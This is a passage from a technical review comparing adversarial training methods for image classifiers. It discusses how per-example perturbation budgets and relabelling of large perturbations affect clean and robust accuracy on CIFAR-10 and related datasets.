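| CIFAR-10 | 82.1 / 50.0 | 84.0 / 50.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.4 / 26.2 | 58.8 / 26.0 |
| SVHN | 89.2 / 45.8 | 91.6 / 45.4 |

Clean accuracy rose by about 2 points even though every full-strength example stayed in training with its original label, and robust accuracy hardly changed. If wrong labels on large perturbations were the main cause of low clean accuracy, adding milder examples shouldn't have helped this much. But the milder examples also reduce the large perturbations' share of the loss, so the experiment doesn't show that large perturbations are harmless.

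### Asking a judge

A limit based on the true boundary would need an ideal judge who can label any image. Huang and colleagues begin with exactly this judge, O, and restrict the attack to perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with O(x + δ) = y of L(θ, x + δ, y)

They also define a "calibrated" robust error, which counts every disagreement with the judge inside the ε-ball, including the invariance-based errors that ordinary robust accuracy misses. They prove that the calibrated error is never smaller than the ordinary robust error, provided the model's and the judge's boundaries differ.

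No such judge is available during training, so the method approximates one. It first finds an ordinary adversarial perturbation δ. A second network then produces a mask M, which multiplies each entry of δ by a number between 0 and 1. If three entries of δ are 8, −8 and 8, and the corresponding mask values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the new entries are 7.2, −4 and 0.8. Unlike truncation under ℓ2, the mask can weaken the harmful part of a perturbation and leave the rest almost intact.

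The mask network learns from two terms. One keeps the classifier's predictions on the masked image close to its predictions on the full adversarial image. The other is β₁ times the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the masked image with the original label. The second term takes the place of the judge, but it comes from the current model, so it weakens any perturbation that fools the model, including those an ideal judge would allow.

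In practice, β₁ therefore works like a control for attack strength. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 increased clean accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1% and reduced accuracy under 100-step PGD from 54.5% to 50.1%. PGD training at a fixed budget reached 83.0% clean accuracy and 51.9% under the same attack.

On a ResNet-18, the method's lead in robust accuracy over fixed-budget PGD training nearly disappears when the attack is PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. Huang and colleagues report 51.3% accuracy for the method, with β₁ at 0.05, and 50.9% for fixed-budget training. The method kept more of its lead on a wide residual network, with 56.0% against 54.2%. Under Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the lead was 1.2 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.7 on the wide network.

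On MNIST, the masks look sensible because they leave most of the perturbation in the background and reduce it on the digit. The method could also train a model at a budget of 0.4, where ordinary PGD training failed to lower its loss. That model had 96.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 0.3. This accuracy doesn't show that the masks preserved the true labels, because the test, like other robustness tests, scored each altered digit against its original label. Tramèr and colleagues found that a perturbation of 0.3 can change the digit people see.

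Huang and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 8/255 to 12/255. As the budget grew, the calibrated models became more robust to PGD, but the sum of their clean and robust accuracy fell slightly. This sum fell more slowly than it did for PGD training or TRADES.

### A judge trained on clean images

Yang and Xu's data-adaptive adversarial training uses a different substitute judge. They add a second classifier, called a calibration network, that learns only from clean images. For an altered image, s is the highest probability this network gives to any class minus the probability it gives to the correct class, after some smoothing. The radius for the next epoch is

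min( ε, (ρ/s) × current radius )

where ρ sets how far a perturbation may go past the calibration network's boundary. Suppose ρ is 0.2, the current radius is 6 and the full budget is 8. If the calibration network gives the wrong class 0.7 and the correct class 0.3, s is 0.4 and the radius falls to 3. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, s is 0.1, so the formula gives 12 and the limit reduces it to 8.

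The value of ρ starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90, so the attacks are weak at first and later go further past the boundary.

Yang and Xu argue that a network trained on clean images can estimate where the natural boundary is, whereas the robust model would only give its own boundary. But this calibration network isn't fully independent of the robust model, because it takes its input from the robust model's feature layers and can't use any features those layers leave out.

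They also give a theoretical reason why a fixed radius lowers clean accuracy. In their toy problem, the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points, identical in shape. The best classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class. According to their proposition, adversarial training under ℓ2 makes the learned clouds round, which removes the information about which features vary little.

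The effect can be large. Suppose the class centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two features have variances of 4 and 0.25. The best classifier gets about 2% of points wrong, while one that treats the clouds as round gets about 17% wrong. However, the formula for the learned shape doesn't contain ε, so it can't be right for very small budgets, where adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training. The formula also doesn't cover separate radii, for which Yang and Xu rely on a simulation.

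On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, data-adaptive training raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 88.3% and AutoAttack accuracy from 43.7% to 44.3%. Combined with TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.2% to 49.8%.

Yang and Xu then raised the upper limit from ε to 1.25ε so that hard-to-fool images could receive larger perturbations. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.9% to 51.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. This suggests that some perturbations had been too small, which reduced robustness.

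### Larger perturbations for robust examples

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) sort correctly classified images into three groups by model margin, which they estimate with DeepFool. The perturbation budget is the group's largest margin for the 40% of images with the smallest margins, the group's average margin for the next 30%, and the group's smallest margin for the remaining 30%. Misclassified images get no perturbation.

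DeepFool is slow, so during training the method replaces the margin with the model's highest class score before conversion to probabilities. Images with a score of up to 2 get a budget of 5/255, those between 2 and 6 get 10/255, and those above 6 get 15/255. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 85.3% and AutoAttack accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 83.5% and 47.7% for a fixed budget of 8/255. On SVHN, the method gained 1 point of clean accuracy and 2 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

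These gains don't come from the budgets alone, because the method also uses a different loss and a teacher network. The teacher is a model trained at 6/255, and the new model learns to match the teacher's scores on clean images.

In a smaller experiment that tests the budgets more directly, Liang and colleagues changed only the lowest group's budget. Raising it from 3/255 to 7/255 lowered clean accuracy only from 85.2% to 84.8% and raised accuracy under PGD from 55.2% to 55.7%. If large perturbations of fragile images were very harmful, more than doubling the budget should have made a bigger difference.

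Fakorede and colleagues make the case for longer perturbations explicitly. They argue that a fixed budget raises the loss much more for vulnerable images than for robust ones, so robust images contribute too little to training. Their margin-weighted method sets each image's budget to

ε = 8/255 × exp(αd)

where d is the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. With α = 0.58, the value for PGD training on CIFAR-10, the budgets look like this.

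| Probability of correct class | Highest other probability | d | Budget (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 14.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 6.0 |

In the earlier linear classifier, the point (3, 4) was 4 units from the boundary after rescaling. A perturbation of length 1 leaves it 3 units away, where its push on the model is 0.047. The margin-weighted rule would lengthen the perturbation to about 1.75 and double the push to 0.095. For a point half a unit from the boundary, the same rule would raise the push from 0.62 to just 0.66.

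A global cutoff on minimum-norm perturbations has the opposite effect. Images far from the model's decision boundary need the longest perturbations to fool the model, so a cutoff such as BAT's shortens theirs first and removes most of their influence on training. BAT's cutoff is meant to concentrate training on vulnerable images and limit damage from failed attacks, whereas Fakorede and colleagues see the weak influence of robust images as the problem to solve.

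Their theoretical support is modest. They prove that a fixed budget raises the loss more for images whose loss is already high, but the proof uses a straight-line approximation of the loss and assumes that a higher loss is always steeper. They also prove that a larger budget can't lower the maximum loss, which is obvious because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Neither result shows that the larger perturbations keep their labels or improve the trained model.

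### Where the gain comes from

The experiments support Fakorede and colleagues more strongly. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, margin weighting raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 51.9% to 54.2% and clean accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8%. With a ResNet-18 on SVHN, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

A second version of the method sets each image's budget from the spread of the predicted probabilities around that of the correct class, and never sets it below 8/255. Even an image that the model assigns to the wrong class with complete certainty would get about 9.7/255. This version reached 54.1% under AutoAttack on the wide network, almost the same as the version that shortens perturbations for vulnerable images. Shortening those perturbations therefore can't explain much of the gain.

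The training schedule explains more of it. Fakorede and colleagues train with a budget of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs before they introduce the separate budgets. They report results for several values of α. At α = 0.1, every separate budget is between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, which is close to using one fixed budget after the 80 epochs at 4/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10, wide residual network | Clean | AutoAttack |
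|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 86.2% | 51.9% |
| Margin-weighted, α = 0.1 | 88.9% | 51.7% |
| Margin-weighted, α = 0.58 | 86.8% | 54.2% |
| Margin-weighted, α = 1.2 | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Margin-weighted, α = 0.58, no gentle start | 84.4% | 53.9% |

The gentle start seems to add 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. The larger budgets then lower clean accuracy by about 2 points and raise robust accuracy by 2 to 2.5 points. This is a good tradeoff, but a slightly larger fixed budget might achieve it too. A much larger fixed budget wouldn't, since 16/255 greatly reduced clean accuracy in Ding and colleagues' tests without improving robust accuracy at 8/255. There is no comparison with a fixed budget of 10/255 or 11/255 that uses the same gentle start.

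### Comparing the methods under AutoAttack

Several of the papers tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at about 8/255. The table compares each method with the fixed-budget PGD model from the same paper, giving clean accuracy and then robust accuracy.

| Method | Fixed budget | Separate limits | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, tested by Yang and Xu | 84.7 / 43.7 | 88.3 / 43.3 | −0.4 |
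| Data-adaptive | 84.7 / 43.7 | 88.3 / 44.3 | +0.7 |
| Moderate-margin | 83.5 / 47.7 | 85.3 / 48.5 | +0.8 |
| Margin-weighted | 84.1 / 48.0 | 83.8 / 50.0 | +2.0 |
| Spread-weighted | 84.1 / 48.0 | 83.6 / 50.0 | +2.1 |

Yang and Xu's fixed-budget model is about 4 points less robust than the others, probably because of robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robust accuracy when adversarial training continues for too long. When Hameed and Buesser trained the same type of network, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.0% at the best epoch to 42.6% at the last, while clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.4%. Yang and Xu's figures look like those of a model from the end of training.

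This changes how good friendly and data-adaptive training look. Compared with Hameed and Buesser's model from the best epoch, the data-adaptive model has 6 points more clean accuracy but almost 4 points less robust accuracy. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different training settings. The TRADES results are a better sign of what data-adaptive training adds, because they start from a stronger baseline. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.6 points.

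Friendly and data-adaptive training, which only shorten perturbations, gained the most clean accuracy, while the methods that lengthen perturbations for confident images gained the most robustness. MMA, which leaves out the adversarial loss for images with large margins, was much less robust than fixed-budget training in the AutoAttack tests by Fakorede and colleagues. MMA differs from the other methods in many ways, but its result doesn't support leaving out that loss.

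### Model margin or true margin?

An image's true margin should determine the limit on how far an attack may move it. The methods in this section instead set the limit using the success of an attack, the model's confidence, or the predictions of a second network trained on the same images. When the model margin differs from the true margin, the limit can be too large or too small.

Suppose an image has a true margin of 10 but a model margin of 2. Perturbations between 2 and 10 keep the correct label but the model gets them wrong, so training should include them. Balaji and colleagues' rule would give this image a radius of 2 or less. Training at that radius can still push the model boundary outwards, which lets the radius grow, but by at most 0.19 per epoch. Training with a fixed budget of 8 would have used perturbations in this range from the start. Friendly training has less of this problem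 because, if it can find a perturbed image within the budget that the model misclassifies, it uses one.

Now suppose the true margin is 2 and the model margin is 10. The model is already too insensitive, since it keeps its old prediction after the correct label has changed. Balaji and colleagues' rule would allow a radius of almost 10, and the margin-weighted rule would give a large budget if the model was confident. Training with either budget would use wrong labels and reinforce the mistake. In the earlier example with unequal true margins, separate limits can therefore leave B's harmless perturbation at full length, but A's would still cross the true boundary.

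For CIFAR-10, the longest margin-weighted perturbations are about 14/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their labels at 8/255, so the share could be higher at 14/255. But the share may not be higher, because the longest perturbations go to images that the model classifies confidently, which people may also find easy to classify.

Balaji and colleagues offer some evidence that the two margins are related. The images they show with small radii are often ambiguous and look like another class after a perturbation of 16/255, while those with large radii remain recognisable. They didn't count how often this happens or ask independent people to label the images.

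In the Squiggles experiments, curves that the network misclassified without any attack were often close to the true boundary, but those it misclassified after a tiny pixel perturbation were no closer than ordinary curves. These results suggest that an error on a clean image is some reason to use a smaller perturbation for that image, and a much stronger reason than the success of a small attack.

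One of Liang and colleagues' experiments supports the same conclusion. When they perturbed misclassified images like the rest instead of treating them separately, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

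## Could a large perturbation be kept and given a different label?

Two published methods keep large perturbations and change the training target, with modest success, but neither has a reliable source of new labels. Oracle-aligned training moves the target part of the way towards the model's own prediction, which raises clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Helper-based training doubles each perturbation and labels the result with an undefended classifier's prediction.

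A correct new label would teach the model where a class ends, which no cutoff can do. In the earlier example with unequal true margins, A had a true margin of 0.2, so a perturbation of 0.5 carried it into another class. Discarding that perturbation only removes the wrong label. Relabeling the perturbed point correctly gives the model an example of the old class at 0 and one of the new class at 0.5, so its boundary has to pass between them. This would directly correct the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues measured in models that kept their original prediction after an image had been changed enough for people to see a different digit.

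### Sorting perturbations by what people would see

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) divides the altered images within a budget into two sets. An image is oracle-invariant if a person would still give it the original's label, and oracle-sensitive if the alteration changes that label. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, a frog altered by 16/255 looks partly like a deer, yet ordinary adversarial training still teaches the model to answer "frog". Ideally, a model would keep the original label on oracle-invariant images and follow the human label on oracle-sensitive ones. If even a person couldn't tell what an image shows, any answer would be acceptable.

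Nobody can label every altered image during training, so Addepalli and colleagues infer its type from the attack that made it. Large gradient-based perturbations of an adversarially trained model tend to resemble another class, and they treat these as oracle-sensitive. Attacks that search at random, such as Square, rarely produce such a resemblance, but Square needs about 5,000 queries per image. To get oracle-invariant images more cheaply, they run PGD on

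L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

LPIPS measures how much two images differ in a network's internal features. The penalty steers the attack away from changes that alter what the image seems to show. It works only if the features can distinguish those changes from other perturbations. The features of an adversarially trained network could do this, but those of an ordinary AlexNet could not, so Addepalli and colleagues compute LPIPS with a running average of the model they are training.

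They also prove that some value of λ makes the attack's best perturbation oracle-invariant. But the proof lets λ grow without limit, and with a large enough penalty the best perturbation is close to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that a useful λ exists. They chose λ by experiment.

### How much the target changes

For CIFAR-10, the training budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises linearly to 16/255 at the last epoch. Until it reaches 12/255, three quarters of the way through, the model's prediction for every altered image has to match its prediction for the clean image. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by calling perturbations of that size imperceptible, which is optimistic because Bartoldson and colleagues found altered images that no longer fit their labels even at 8/255.

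In the last quarter, the two types alternate. For the oracle-invariant type, the target is still the model's prediction for the clean image. For the oracle-sensitive type, the attack first finds a perturbation δ̂ at a reference budget of 16/255 or more, then clips it to the current budget to get δ̃. The loss is

KL( f(x + δ̃) ‖ α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ̂) )

Here f gives the model's class probabilities, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method therefore also truncates the perturbation, but takes part of the target from the untruncated version.

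Suppose the model gives the clean frog probabilities of 0.9 for frog and 0.1 for deer, and gives the image at x + δ̂ 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 0.8, the target is

- frog: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- deer: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24

The image is still labelled a frog, but with less certainty. On CIFAR-10, α starts at 1 and falls to 0.8 only at the end of training, so the method never relabels more strongly than that. It relabels in only half the steps in the last quarter of training, or about an eighth of all steps.

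The second prediction in the target comes from the model itself and is used in place of a human judgment. This is reasonable if the model's prediction changes roughly where people's judgments do. If the model is already too insensitive and still predicts "frog" at x + δ̂, the target stays "frog" and training doesn't correct the mistake.

### Results at 8/255 and 16/255

Oracle-aligned training builds on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds a second attack, on the model's weights, to TRADES to flatten the loss. The table compares a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with fixed-budget models. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack. Addepalli and colleagues rely more on the Square attack at 16/255 because its perturbations are less likely to change the correct label.

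| Training and largest budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| AWP, 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| AWP, 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% | 24.16% |
| Oracle-aligned, 16/255 | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

Oracle-aligned training gave nearly as much robustness as PGD training at 16/255 under Square, with clean accuracy 15 points higher. Compared with AWP at 8/255, its accuracy was 1.0 point higher under AutoAttack and 2.7 points higher under Square, but 0.2 points lower on clean images. On a wide residual network, it outperformed AWP by 1.9 points under AutoAttack, again with almost the same clean accuracy.

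The new targets explain only a small part of this. Addepalli and colleagues also trained versions of the ResNet-18 with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| No relabelling (α = 1) | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| No LPIPS penalty | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
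| Neither | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Neither, with a fixed budget of 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

Gradually raising the budget added 5.5 points of clean accuracy. Relabelling added 1.0 point on clean images and 0.8 points under the GAMA attack at 8/255. The gains from relabelling are small but probably real, since the standard deviations over three training runs were below 0.2 points.

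At 16/255, relabelling lowered accuracy under GAMA by 0.9 points and made almost no difference under Square. The drop under GAMA may be desirable, because a test that uses the original labels would count a correct answer of "deer" as an error. Relabelling is mainly supposed to improve the model's agreement with people on images that have changed class. Addepalli and colleagues measured clean accuracy and robustness but not that agreement, so we can't tell from their figures whether the drop is desirable.

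In the paper's examples, low-contrast images come to look like another class at smaller budgets, while high-contrast images remain recognisable at larger ones. The method's lead over AWP was also larger on high-contrast test images. Contrast might help set separate limits for different images, because it depends on the image alone and not on a model's predictions, but the training method doesn't use it.

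### Doubling the perturbation

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds examples perturbed beyond the budget and changes their labels completely, to stop the decision boundary from moving too far. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training enlarges the margin more than necessary in some adversarial directions, which hurts clean accuracy. Liang and colleagues address the same problem with separate budgets.

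*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as TRADES with an extra term for these "helper" examples. The loss is

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) + γ · L(θ, x + 2δ, ỹ)

The first two terms are the same as in TRADES. The third uses the helper example, which is twice as far from the clean image x as the adversarial example is. Its label ỹ is the class that a classifier trained only on clean images predicts at x + δ. The coefficients β and γ set the weights.

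For example, suppose the budget is 8 and an attack on an image of a frog uses all of it, so the helper example is at 16. The ordinary classifier classifies the image at 8 as a deer, so the helper example is labeled "deer". Suppose also that the robust model's boundary in this direction is at 20, and that its log-odds for frog fall by 0.5 per unit of distance.

| Boundary at | Probability of frog at 8 | Probability of deer at 16 | Helper loss |
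|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Moving the boundary from 20 to 12 lowers the helper loss by 2.0 and raises the KL term by only about 0.11. The TRADES loss alone would not favor this move, because it does not penalize a boundary at 20. The helper example penalizes a margin beyond 16 while the KL term penalizes a boundary within the first 8 units, so the boundary should settle between 8 and 16.

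The label is the weak point because it may not match the image. With a budget of 8/255, the helper example is at 16/255, where many CIFAR-10 images still look like their original class, according to Addepalli and colleagues. The ordinary classifier may also have been wrong at x + δ, since such classifiers are easy to fool. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the added examples "wrongly labelled". HAT uses ỹ to limit the margin in directions where an ordinary classifier's prediction changes quickly, so ỹ doesn't need to match what a person would see. This approach assumes that robustness beyond the budget isn't worth the loss in clean accuracy.

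If the ordinary classifier still classifies x + δ as "frog", the helper example at 16 also gets the label "frog". It then pushes the boundary further out instead of holding it back.

For a small network, the AutoAttack results support HAT's approach. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT models trained without extra data, presumably on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 had 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 80.53% and 49.42%, so HAT's clean accuracy was over 4 points higher with almost the same robustness. *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, also describes HAT as improving on TRADES in this way.

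On a wide residual network, HAT had 86.12% clean and 51.75% robust accuracy, no better than the 86.21% and 51.92% of the fixed-budget PGD model that Fakorede and colleagues trained. The training settings differ between papers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the helper examples.

### Are the hardest examples learned too well?

Both methods treat some altered images as harmful to training when they carry their original labels. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) makes a related argument about the altered images that still fool a model after adversarial training. It argues that the model has learned these images too well, whereas the usual view is that it hasn't learned them well enough.

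In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, a PGD attack changed the logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) less on test images that the model then got wrong than on those it still classified correctly. The change was measured as the average squared difference in each group. In a model trained on clean images and tested with random noise, the logits changed more on the images it got wrong, as one would expect. The pattern was similar with other networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

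Wang and Liu conclude that training has made the model ignore the perturbations on these images, and that the real problem is a decision boundary too close to them. But the small change in scores has a simpler explanation. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 on one image and by 10 on another. Reducing the first lead by 2 causes a misclassification, while reducing the second by 5 does not. The misclassified image has the smaller change because it started with the smaller lead, so excessive learning isn't needed to explain the result.

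Wang and Liu sort images by the model's answer after the attack, so their failures include images that the model misclassified from the start. Their PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 82.9% clean accuracy and 50.6% accuracy under PGD, which implies that about a third of the failures were already errors on clean images. A better test would compare images on which the correct class had a similar lead before the attack.

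Their remedy, robust perception, asks the scores to change at an even rate along the perturbation. If z gives the logits and x̃ is the point a fraction α of the way from x to the adversarial example x′, the extra loss is the mean squared difference between

(z(x̃) − z(x)) / α and (z(x′) − z(x̃)) / (1 − α)

They set α to 0.5. If a score is 6 on the clean image, 5 halfway and 2 at the end, the two rates are −2 and −6, and the squared difference is 16. If the halfway score is 4 instead, both rates are −4 and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if the score doesn't change, so this term encourages the score to change at a constant rate but doesn't stop the model from ignoring a perturbation. The adversarial example keeps its original label in the main loss.

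The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. ReBAT is a recent method that averages the model's weights during training and reduces the learning rate more gently.

| Dataset, network and base method | Without robust perception | With robust perception |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62 | 80.02 / 47.47 |
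| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.22 / 24.88 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network, ReBAT | 85.25 / 54.78 | 86.76 / 54.97 |

The gains are modest and mostly on one side of the tradeoff. They show that smoother scores can help, but they don't show that excessive learning of hard examples was the problem.

The paper gives mixed theoretical support for removing the hardest examples, and no experimental support. If the model has learned these examples too well, training harder on them is pointless, which favours leaving them out. But Wang and Liu argue that the perturbations hold information the model needs to place its boundary, so they keep every one and change the objective. On balance, their argument counts against removal. They didn't train a model without the hard examples, which would have settled the question.

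Evidence about "hard" examples is less relevant to cutoffs than it may seem, because "hard" here doesn't mean "large". All the perturbations were made under one fixed budget, and an image that the model gets wrong within 8/255 is close to the decision boundary. A minimum-norm attack would ideally find a short perturbation for that image, which a cutoff would leave unchanged.

### The price of a new label

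Relabelling requires a new label for images far from the training data, where models are least reliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at every training step. Truncation avoids this problem because it uses only a threshold and the original label.

HAT requires training a second classifier first and running it on every adversarial example, and the model also has to process the helper examples. *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (2022) groups HAT with methods that transfer knowledge from third-party models. Oracle-aligned training doesn't need the second classifier and took about as long as AWP on the same hardware (7 hours 16 minutes against 7 hours 27 minutes), but it requires choosing the reference budget, the schedule, λ and α. Calibrated adversarial training also uses a model in place of an ideal judge,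 but it uses the model's output to weaken the perturbation, so it doesn't need a new label.

A cutoff that is too low wastes a useful example, while a wrong new label trains the model away from a correct answer. HAT uses the new label in full, whereas oracle-aligned training limits this risk by moving the target only a fifth of the way toward it. That smaller change also limits what the model can learn when the new label is correct.

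None of these papers trains one model on truncated perturbations and another on the same perturbations with new labels. The closest comparison comes from Addepalli and colleagues, who tested oracle-aligned training and two methods that stop the attack early on a ResNet-18. Friendly training with a budget of 12/255 had 80.3% clean accuracy and 45.1% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. ATES, which stops PGD once the wrong class leads by a set amount, had 81.0% and 49.1%. Oracle-aligned training had 80.2% and 50.9%, but it also used weight perturbation and weight averaging. AWP, which also perturbs the weights but doesn't relabel, reached 49.9% AutoAttack accuracy, so at most about 1 point of oracle-aligned training's 1.8-point lead over ATES could come from the new labels.
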